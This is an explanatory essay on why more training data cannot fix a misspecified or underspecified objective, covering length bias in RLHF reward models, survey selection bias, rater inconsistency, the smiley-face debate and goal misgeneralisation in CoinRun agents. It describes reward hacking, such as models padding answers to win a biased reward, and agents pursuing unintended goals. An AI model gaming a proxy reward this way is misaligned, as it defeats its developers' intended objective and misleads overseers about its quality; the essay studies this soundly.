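# Can more training data make up for a poorly specified objective?

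## What does it mean to specify a task to a learning system?

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to examples or scores, so nobody has to write out the rules it follows. The designers still have to indicate what counts as success. Everything they use to do this is the *specification*: the number that training pushes up or down, the answers people have marked as correct, the choice of cases, and any written instructions. The *intended objective* is what the designers actually want, whether or not anyone has put it into words. It is usually hard to measure, so training optimises a measurable stand-in, the *proxy*.

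*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses "specification" at least as broadly, and includes the training algorithm. For example, Q-learning settles on behaviour that ignores the chance of a person interrupting, while SARSA, another standard learning algorithm, does not. A designer who picks one of them has therefore decided something about what the system should do, perhaps without noticing.

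When a system misbehaves, its designers can nearly always collect more data. How much that helps depends on what is wrong with the specification.

### An assistant that learns from ratings

Suppose a company wants to build a language model that answers questions accurately and usefully. Nobody can compute usefulness, so the company shows people pairs of answers to the same question and asks which is better. The raters mostly judge well, but they slightly favour longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this preference in three public datasets. The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs from WebGPT, a question-answering project with human raters, 59.6% of pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% of pairs in a dataset where a language model had been instructed to write good and bad answers.

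Some of the preference for longer answers is legitimate. Thorough explanations tend to be longer than vague ones, and users sometimes ask for detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. So the company cannot fix the problem by treating length as irrelevant.

The specification for this assistant usually has four parts. The first is the reward or loss, the number that training raises or lowers. Here it is a score that a second model computes after learning from the ratings. The second is the labels, which are the raters' verdicts. A rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button adds *random error*, which is unrelated to the content of the question or the answers. The raters' bias towards longer answers is *systematic error* because it depends on a feature of the output, so a model can learn it. The third part is the choice of examples. If the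 company never includes a question whose best answer is one word, nothing in the data shows that one word can be best. The range and frequency of the cases it includes make up the *training distribution*, and all other cases are *out of distribution*. The fourth part is a written statement, such as a guideline asking raters to disregard padding or an instruction to the assistant itself.

### How training uses the specification

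In supervised learning, the designers supply inputs together with the outputs they want, called labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. Language models are first trained this way on text from the web. For example, if the last word of a sentence is hidden, the visible part is the input and the hidden word is the label. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the hidden word. Kenton and colleagues note that the web's biases and factual errors therefore become part of the labels. An assistant is then usually trained with supervised learning again, on sample answers that people have written.

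In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number, the reward, so designers don't need to supply example outputs. Training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. In chess, the reward can be the result of the game, which is easy to compute and is what the designers want to improve. Open-ended questions have no such reward. Over many rounds of training, the system also tries outputs that no designer foresaw, and the reward must score those correctly too.

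A *reward model* supplies the missing signal. It is a model that learns from human or machine judgements to score outputs, and the usual recipe rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

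If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance. Training fits the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question leaves these probabilities unchanged. Suppose two answers differ only in length and raters pick the longer one 55.7% of the time. The fitted gap is then $\ln(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23 points.

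The assistant next trains by reinforcement learning on these scores, with a brake. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of answer, so the designers subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Training maximises the average of

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting or reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the brake. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the *KL divergence*, measures how far the assistant's outputs have moved: for each answer that the assistant gives, take the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the assistant than under the reference model, and average. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to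 $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$.

That exponential can amplify a slight bias. Singhal and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.04. At the optimum, a gap of 0.23 points would multiply the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, roughly 300. Real training stops well before the optimum, but it moves in the same direction. In their experiment, the average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230, and when they compared only answers of similar length, just 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also tried a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% with the learned reward model. The team acknowledges that the judges may also have had a length bias. Length mattered less on the technical answers, where about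 half of the gain was unrelated to it.

*Reward hacking* is when a system scores well on the proxy by doing something that fails the intended objective. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which increasing the proxy score any more worsens performance on the intended objective.

### Three ways to miss the intended objective

*Estimation error* comes from having finitely many examples, and more data of the same sort removes it. After 100 comparisons, a measured preference of 55.7% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The company could not distinguish that from no preference, and its reward model might just as easily pick up a chance preference for numbered lists. With WebGPT's roughly 19,600 comparisons, the standard error is about a third of a percentage point.

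*Misspecification* is a fault in the reward, the label or the form of the model that would remain even with unlimited data. The raters' preference for longer answers is an example, to the extent that it exceeds what length really adds to an answer. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would make the 55.7% estimate more precise and the reward model more faithful to it, but would not move it towards 50%.

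Designers can try to correct such a fault by hand, with mixed results so far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, giving each a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong one. All five had a length bias. An older model favoured padding, but several newer ones, whose makers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalised it so heavily that concise wrong answers could score higher than long correct ones. Lamparth and colleagues instead subtracted points for length during training. Answers became shorter as intended, but the assistant also expressed more confidence and got more free-form factual questions wrong. The same training without the penalty had not changed confidence or accuracy.

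*Underspecification* means that several different goals or rules fit the training data equally well. Suppose that in every pair the company collects, the more accurate answer is also the longer one. Scoring by accuracy and scoring by length then rank every pair the same way, and a million more pairs of the same sort would not separate them. A few hundred pairs that set a short correct answer against a long wrong one might do so. It helps to distinguish underspecification from misspecification because no label in this example is wrong, although Kenton and colleagues use "misspecification" for both. In preference data generally, many reward functions explain the same comparisons, and Lamparth and colleagues note that this holds whatever the sample size.

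Underspecification can stay hidden until a system meets a case from outside its training distribution. The system may then show *goal misgeneralisation*, which means it keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. For example, an assistant that was not trained on yes-or-no questions might answer one with six fluent paragraphs.

### The case for more data

Data has a good record of making up for shortcomings elsewhere. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied the modest problem of choosing between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Researchers had been comparing algorithms for this problem on a million words of text or less. Banko and Brill trained four simple algorithms on up to a billion words. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in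 data and was still rising at the end. They suggested that researchers focus more on building larger annotated collections and less on comparing methods on small ones.

Eight years later Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, turned this into a general maxim that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Their best evidence was a trillion-word collection that Google had released in 2006, taken from unfiltered web pages full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, with no annotation by hand. It was a million times larger than the carefully corrected collection that earlier researchers had used, and they judged that its size outweighed its faults. They also described a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well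 with millions.

Research on large language models then turned the maxim into a formula. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and computing power, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for data is about 0.095, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 20%. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) observes that the reason for the curve's shape is still unclear. The curve is nevertheless regular enough for developers to plan how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text.

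The strongest version of the claim is that mistakes in individual examples cancel out, a large enough collection includes rare cases, and effort usually does more good when it goes into data than into refining anything else.

All of these results measure error on data like the training data. Banko and Brill did test on the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text, but that is also edited English, and "then" is correct in the same contexts. Their labels were also close to perfect, because the aim was to choose the word that a careful writer would choose, and edited text records that choice. Halevy and colleagues acknowledged this condition, writing that speech recognition and translation had succeeded because people transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons, which leaves a vast supply of the behaviour that the designers want to automate.

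The condition is visible in the scaling laws as well. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

with constants fitted to experiments. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the terms: the last reflects finite data, the middle one the limits of model size, and $E$ is the loss of an ideal model, which equals the entropy (the inherent unpredictability) of the text. More data shrinks only the last term. A model that reached $E$ would match the distribution of its training text perfectly, mistakes included.

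Whether that distribution is the right target is a separate and older question. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed learning machines, including a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He wrote that if such a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine in charge of launching weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice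 national survival to win on points. Training it on more games under the same rules would only make it better at winning on points.

### Data that the model makes itself

For many tasks, no large set of examples of the wanted behaviour exists, and hiring people to produce one is slow and expensive. One alternative is *self-generated data*, which consists of examples, tasks or judgements that come from the model being trained or from an earlier version of it. Its three main forms differ in who or what decides that an output is good.

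The simplest method is to reuse a model's outputs as training examples. This can happen by accident. Kenton and colleagues predicted in 2021 that text from language models would spread across the web and enter later training sets, making models more confident in what they already produce. Repeatedly training on model outputs can also cause *model collapse*, a loss of diversity and accuracy. Banko and Brill had earlier reused outputs deliberately. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, had them label more text, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" was 96.2% with the correct labels alone, 97.2% after adding machine labels from 100 million words, and 95.9% after adding them from 500 million. When they kept every machine label, whether or not the classifiers agreed, accuracy at 500 million words was 76.0%.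 Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%.

Another way to specify a task is to use a *checker* (the literature says "verifier"), a program or model that marks each output right or wrong. The checker might run code against tests or compare a calculation's final line with a known answer. When its marks serve as the reward, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The supply of marked examples is then limited mainly by computing power, and the checker contains a large part of the specification. A company could easily write a checker that fails any answer over 200 words, but a checker for usefulness is much harder to write.

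In the remaining form, the model scores its own outputs, for example by comparing two of its answers or grading one against written criteria. This works for any task the model can discuss and needs neither raters nor a checker. But if the company's assistant has learned from its raters to treat length as a sign of quality, that bias can affect its scores as well as its answers.

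## Which errors does more data remove, and which does it leave?

Doubling the number of ratings a company collects halves the variance of any estimate based on them. Whether the estimate also gets closer to the truth depends on what caused the errors in the ratings.

### Labels that are wrong at random

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, but with probability $r$ a rater's finger slips and the opposite choice goes into the dataset. A then wins recorded comparisons at the rate

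$$\tilde p = (1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2r)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If a fraction $r$ of clicks are slips, they multiply every preference's distance from 50% by $1-2r$, so they never reverse a preference as long as $r$ is below one half. If 60% of raters prefer A and 30% of clicks are slips, A wins 54% of the recorded comparisons. The company will still rank A first, but A's margin above 50% is 4 percentage points instead of 10.

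More data makes up for this. Near 50%, the standard error of a measured rate is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, with or without slips. To place the preference for A two standard errors above 50%, the company needs 100 comparisons from careful raters or 625 from these raters. If a fraction $r$ of labels is wrong, the data required grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2r)^2$. That factor is 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, just over 6 at 30%, and 100 at 45%. At 50% the labels carry no signal, and above 50% they favor the wrong option.

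But extra data does not restore the size of the preference. With 30% slips, a true preference of 80% looks like 62%, and the Bradley–Terry score gap is 0.49 instead of 1.39. A company that knows $r$ can correct this with the formula above. Otherwise, its reward model will rank the answers correctly but understate how much better the good ones are, which matters when designers weigh the score against something else, such as the KL penalty.

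Neural networks cope well with this kind of error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises research showing that they often lose only moderate performance when a substantial share of their labels is random. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If 80% of the labels in a collection of photographs in ten categories are replaced with a category drawn at random, the correct label still appears on 28% of the photographs of each kind, and each wrong label on only 8%. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of photograph will therefore learn the correct one.

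More data can make up for wrong labels only if the errors are spread out and there are many labels for similar cases. If 60% of husky photographs are labelled "wolf", the most common label is wrong, and adding more photographs labelled the same way won't correct it. If each label independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, a majority of three labels is wrong 22% of the time, while a majority of 25 is wrong less than 2% of the time. A company with a million comparisons may have only three for some rare kind of question, and another million on common questions would not help with that one. In reinforcement learning, the system can also drift towards outputs that a checker happens to mark incorrectly.

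### Labels that are wrong in one direction

Suppose that raters click accurately but choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which is within the range that Singhal and colleagues measured in public datasets. They should choose it 50% of the time, which would leave no gap in score between the two answers.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, write out the loss that reward models usually minimise. Applied to these pairs, with $q$ the share of raters who pick the longer answer and $d$ the gap between the two scores, it is

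$$-q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-d), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = q$, so the fitted gap is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The number of comparisons does not appear in that expression. At $q = 0.6$ the gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the sample happens to show exactly 60%, the figures are:

| Comparisons | Standard error of the 60% | 95% confidence interval | Fitted gap |
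|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50.4% to 69.6% | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 57.0% to 63.0% | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 59.9% to 60.1% | 0.41 |

With 100 comparisons, the company can barely rule out the correct value of 50%, but with a million it rules that value out by about 200 standard errors.

An unbiased sample of 25 comparisons has a standard error of 10 points, the same size as these raters' bias. A million of their comparisons therefore estimate the correct figure about as accurately as 25 from unbiased raters. Halving the bias quadruples this equivalent sample size, and with a bias of one point it would be 2,500. A company with nearly unbiased raters can therefore keep benefiting from more data for quite a while.

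### The closest wrong answer

Even if the labels are correct, the model may be unable to represent them. Halbert White analyzed this case in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica* 50, no. 1, 1982). Maximum likelihood is the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and training with cross-entropy is one version of it.

Lecture notes from Stanford give the core of the argument. Let $g$ be the distribution that really produces the data and $f_\theta$ the model's distribution when its parameters are $\theta$. As data accumulates, the average log-likelihood approaches

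$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta(X)] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(X)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, f_\theta)$$

The first term on the right does not involve $\theta$, so maximizing the probability of the data means minimizing the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. If some setting of the parameters reproduces $g$, training finds it. If none does, then under fairly mild conditions training finds the closest distribution that the model can express. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book, adds that even when the model is badly wrong, the estimates often still follow a normal distribution around the parameters of that closest distribution. Error bars can therefore shrink as usual around a wrong answer, without their shape revealing the error.

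The Bradley–Terry model offers a small example. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each pair. The model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent this cycle. If the company collects equal numbers of all three pairs, the best fit gives every answer the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, no matter how many comparisons there are.

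Suppose instead that 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, and each of the other two pairs makes up 10%. The best fit now predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, which is nearly right. But it predicts that B beats C and C beats A only 46% of the time each, so it gets both of those preferences backwards. "Closest" in White's result means closest on average over the training distribution, so a model that has to be wrong somewhere will tend to be wrong where it has few examples.

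A more flexible model can close the distance to $g$, and modern networks are very flexible. But $g$ is the distribution of the labels people recorded, including the bias in those labels.

### Who gets into the data

Even with accurate labels and a flexible model, the way examples were selected can cause errors. Survey statisticians have the best theory of these errors, because they have long had to decide how far to trust a large sample of whoever happened to respond.

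Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error. Take a population of $N$ people, of whom $n$ end up in the data, and some quantity $G$, such as whether a person plans to vote for a candidate. The average in the data differs from the average in the population by

$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

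Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$ in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $G$ and being in the data, across the whole population. If the candidate's supporters are a little less likely to answer the phone, $\rho$ is slightly negative. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to be included.

Random sampling works because it keeps $\rho$ down to around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which for the 231.6 million eligible US voters of 2016 is about 0.00007. When people select themselves, nothing holds the correlation that low. Meng imagined pooling all the polls from the end of that year's presidential campaign and guessed, very roughly, that they would cover 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. From a large online election survey he estimated $\rho$ for Trump supporters at about −0.005. Setting the resulting error equal to that of a simple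 random sample gives an effective sample size of

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{N-n} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{1}{0.005^2} \approx 404$$

These 2.3 million responses carry about as much information as 400 from a random sample. In an evenly divided electorate, a correlation this small arises if 0.95% of the candidate's supporters respond and 1.05% of everyone else does. The pooled poll would then put the candidate at 47.5%, with a nominal margin of error of about 0.06 points, and the true figure of 50% would be about 76 standard errors away. Meng called this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

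The identity's middle term goes to zero as $n$ approaches $N$, so a nearly complete record can be more accurate than a small survey even if its selection is worse. In Meng's comparison, a self-reported dataset covering 80% of a population is more accurate than a 1% survey with a 60% response rate unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. A company training an assistant cannot collect a nearly complete record, because people will always ask questions that it has not collected.

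The dataset alone is not enough to estimate $\rho$ either, because it doesn't show how the people in it differ from everyone else. Statisticians can give extra weight to groups they know are underrepresented, but weights correct only for differences that someone measured. Finding the remaining error requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result.

### A test on vaccination surveys

During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provided such a benchmark by counting the doses that states reported. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received at least one dose.

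The largest survey recruited through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 its estimate of vaccine uptake was 17 percentage points too high, and it would still have been 14 to 20 points too high if the CDC's numbers were off by 5%. Its effective sample size in April was below 10. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high in May. An online panel run by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses per wave, but it recruited people by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to those without internet access. It was about 4 points off in mid-May, and its confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

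Part of the reason was that, even after weighting, the Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. But the Census survey did adjust for education and race, and it still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points.

Surveys in other countries had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) reports that in India, a survey of about 25,000 people overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 points on average, while one of 2,700 people overestimated it by 14. Pooling many surveys would not necessarily have helped. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) found that 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the benchmark, and 24 of those 29 gave overestimates.

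*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in defence of the Facebook survey, agrees that the survey overestimated vaccination and that size does not guarantee accuracy. It objects that no single number can summarise how suitable a survey is for every purpose. People used this one largely to follow changes over time and differences between places, and a constant error cancels out of such comparisons. That is a fair point in principle, but the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. Its ranking of the states matched the CDC's poorly in March (rank correlation 0.31) and much better by May (0.78).

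In preference data, the same defence applies to a rater who is equally generous to every answer, but not to one who favours longer answers, because length varies between answers.

### What human ratings contain

Meng's identity assumes that the recorded answers are true. That is reasonable for vaccination, since most people know whether they have had a dose. But someone asked which of two chatbot replies is more considerate may have no settled view to report.

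Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward model fitted to people's judgements, and treats each judgement as a noisy reading of a stable preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk question whether these preferences are stable. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from reading distressing material, come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in that state, and the state shifts their choices by $\delta$, the overall preference rate moves by $f\delta$. With 20% of labels shifted by 15 points, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47, and the fitted reward gap is 0.12. This holds even if raters never influence each other.

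Shared working conditions do separate damage. Raters at the same contractor see similar material on similar schedules, so their errors may be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey design, in which clusters of $m$ people with correlation $c$ between members reduce $N$ raters to an effective number of

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\,c}$$

For 1,000 raters in five clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is about 48. If the company hires 9,000 more people through the same five contractors, that number rises only to about 50, but if it hires them through 45 new contractors of the same size, it rises to 478. When contractors err in different directions, their errors are systematic within each contractor and random across them, so more data helps if it comes from new contractors. Even then, it does not remove an error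 that all contractors share.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation between RLHF raters, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, a related but different job. Testing the idea directly would mean checking whether raters' preferences drift as their exposure to such material builds up, but the companies that hold the necessary records have not published them.

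There is better evidence that many ratings are unstable. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which the same person rated identical or similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with language models, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of similar pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 37%.

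Ghafouri and colleagues found that these inconsistencies skewed in one direction, so collecting more ratings would not average them out as it would random errors. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Adding annotators from the same pool would keep the same mix of consistent and inconsistent annotators, so the verdicts would remain more lenient than those of the consistent annotators alone.

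It is unclear how much of the 18.6% comes from filtering alone, because an appendix to the paper reports reversals on 17 prompts when only consistent annotators vote and on 11 when only inconsistent ones do. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It measures how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's scores in general, so someone who carefully separates mild cases from severe ones could count as inconsistent. Consistent annotators are not necessarily correct either, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

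One objection is that a richer statistical model could absorb the problem, for example by estimating a separate bias for each annotator. This can work when annotators differ, because the differences show up in the data. It can't correct a bias that all annotators share, because that bias would produce the same data as a shared preference.

Raters' mistaken beliefs about the system being trained can produce a shared bias of this kind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Raters who assume the car will drive perfectly prefer the cliff road. If the trained car is slightly clumsy, it learns from those labels to take a route it cannot drive safely. In an experiment with human raters, priming them with different beliefs about the system's abilities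 significantly changed their preferences.

This is one systematic error that more data can sometimes fix. Dandekar and colleagues note that with unlimited, noise-free preferences and a car that can learn any way of driving, raters are right to assume perfect driving. The labels stay the same, but the car becomes good enough to follow them. More data doesn't fix a preference for padded answers, because padding doesn't become useful when the model improves.

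Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators a few items twice to check their consistency, and estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This would catch people who answer at random, but not an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the company meant "informative", because that person would give the same answer both times.

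## Why can a system trained on correct examples still learn the wrong goal?

Suppose a company labels every answer in its dataset correctly. Those labels still cover only the cases in the dataset. Several rules can fit all of these cases but give different results on others, and training may produce one the company didn't intend.

### The smile classifier

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make superintelligent machines care about people. Engineers would train a simple system to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then use the trained system to reward more powerful machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

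Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the objection self-contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do. In an email to Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2006) similarly argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, its recogniser will be better than a person's and smileys will not fool it.

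Yudkowsky (2006) answered that email by arguing that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same examples, could give the same result. That result would look foolish only in comparison with what the programmers intended. Hibbard (2006) then asked Yudkowsky to choose between claiming that such machines would fail at intelligence and claiming that they would succeed at intelligence but fail at friendliness. Hibbard thought the smiley example depended on a machine being generally intelligent but absurdly bad at recognising people. In 2008 Yudkowsky put the original objection more clearly, saying that telling two pictures apart is different from deciding which of them belongs in a category. Suppose the training set contains smiling people labelled "yes", and frowning people, cats and boats labelled "no". Both "smiling people" and "smiling people and smileys" fit every label. Even a machine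 that could perfectly distinguish smiling people from smileys would have no label that favours the first rule.

Counting the possible rules shows how little the number of labels helps. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take $2^{65536}$ forms. A rule answers yes or no for each form, so there are $2^{2^{65536}}$ rules. Each newly labelled image eliminates half of those that remain, and after a billion labels there are still

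$$2^{\,2^{65536} - 10^9}$$

rules that fit. On its own, this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to problems that neural networks solve well. Networks don't choose at random among the rules that fit. Their structure and training procedure make some rules much likelier than others, a tendency that researchers call *inductive bias*. The smiley argument therefore establishes that the labels leave the matter open, but not that training would go wrong. That depends on the inductive bias, including whatever a model brings from earlier training on other data.

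Hibbard's better reply was to change the design. The first email to Yudkowsky had pointed to a 2004 proposal in which the machine never stops learning to recognise happiness, and people keep correcting it by agreeing or disagreeing. This would supply labels for cases that nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, arguing that people have no reason to correct the machine about molecular smileys while it is too weak to make them, and that their frowns count for little once it can make them in vast numbers. That argument works only if the machine goes from harmless to unstoppable without first making visible mistakes that people can correct. An ordinary product makes many such mistakes, so its developers can collect the missing labels as they go.

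### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) measured the problem in working systems. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data (examples from the training distribution reserved for testing).

One illustration is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. A transmission rate of 0.4 per day with a 5-day infectious period gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.25 with a 20-day period. The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak, the first has 15% of the population infected at once and the second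 has 48%. Perfect case counts from those weeks would establish the growth rate but not the peak, while a small study of how long patients stay infectious could determine the peak.

Their main experiment on images used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of a classifier called ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection. They tested all the copies on ordinary held-out photographs and on distorted ones. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

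| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied about 20 times as much. Choosing the copy with the best score on ordinary photographs would not have helped, because that score was at most weakly related to the scores on distorted ones.

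The larger model and its extra data greatly raised every average. They also made the copies more alike on pixelated photographs but less alike on photographs with altered contrast. Because the model and the data grew together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. The spread between copies also understates the problem, because changing the seed samples only a few of the models that fit the training data. All 50 ResNet-50 copies lost more than half their accuracy on pixelated photographs, so what they learned in common was also fragile.

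### The coin at the end of the level

A system that acts can fail in a more organised way than a fragile classifier, which mostly makes mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any.

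Langosco and colleagues trained agents (systems that choose actions) on 100,000 computer-generated game levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. Throughout training, agents therefore earned the same reward whether their goal was to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

When the team moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Because an agent can hit a coin by accident on its way, the team also worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible one. The agents collected the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so it still had some influence on their behavior. The team then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in a small share of levels. With a share of 2%, agents collected the coin much more often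 in the test levels, and larger shares improved the results further.

The original agents might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall. To find out which, the team made the end wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and went through every time. But the critic, the component of the agent that estimates future reward, gave estimates that were highest beside the wall and no different when a coin was visible. The critic and the component that chooses actions had learned different wrong rules, even though they trained together on the same correct rewards.

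*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. It occurs when a system in a new setting has the abilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. A system has the ability to do a task if a little extra tuning would be enough for it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can describe the system as doing well at that goal. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally. It also excludes simple breakdowns, such as an agent that got stuck near the edge of its map when the team turned its view upside down.

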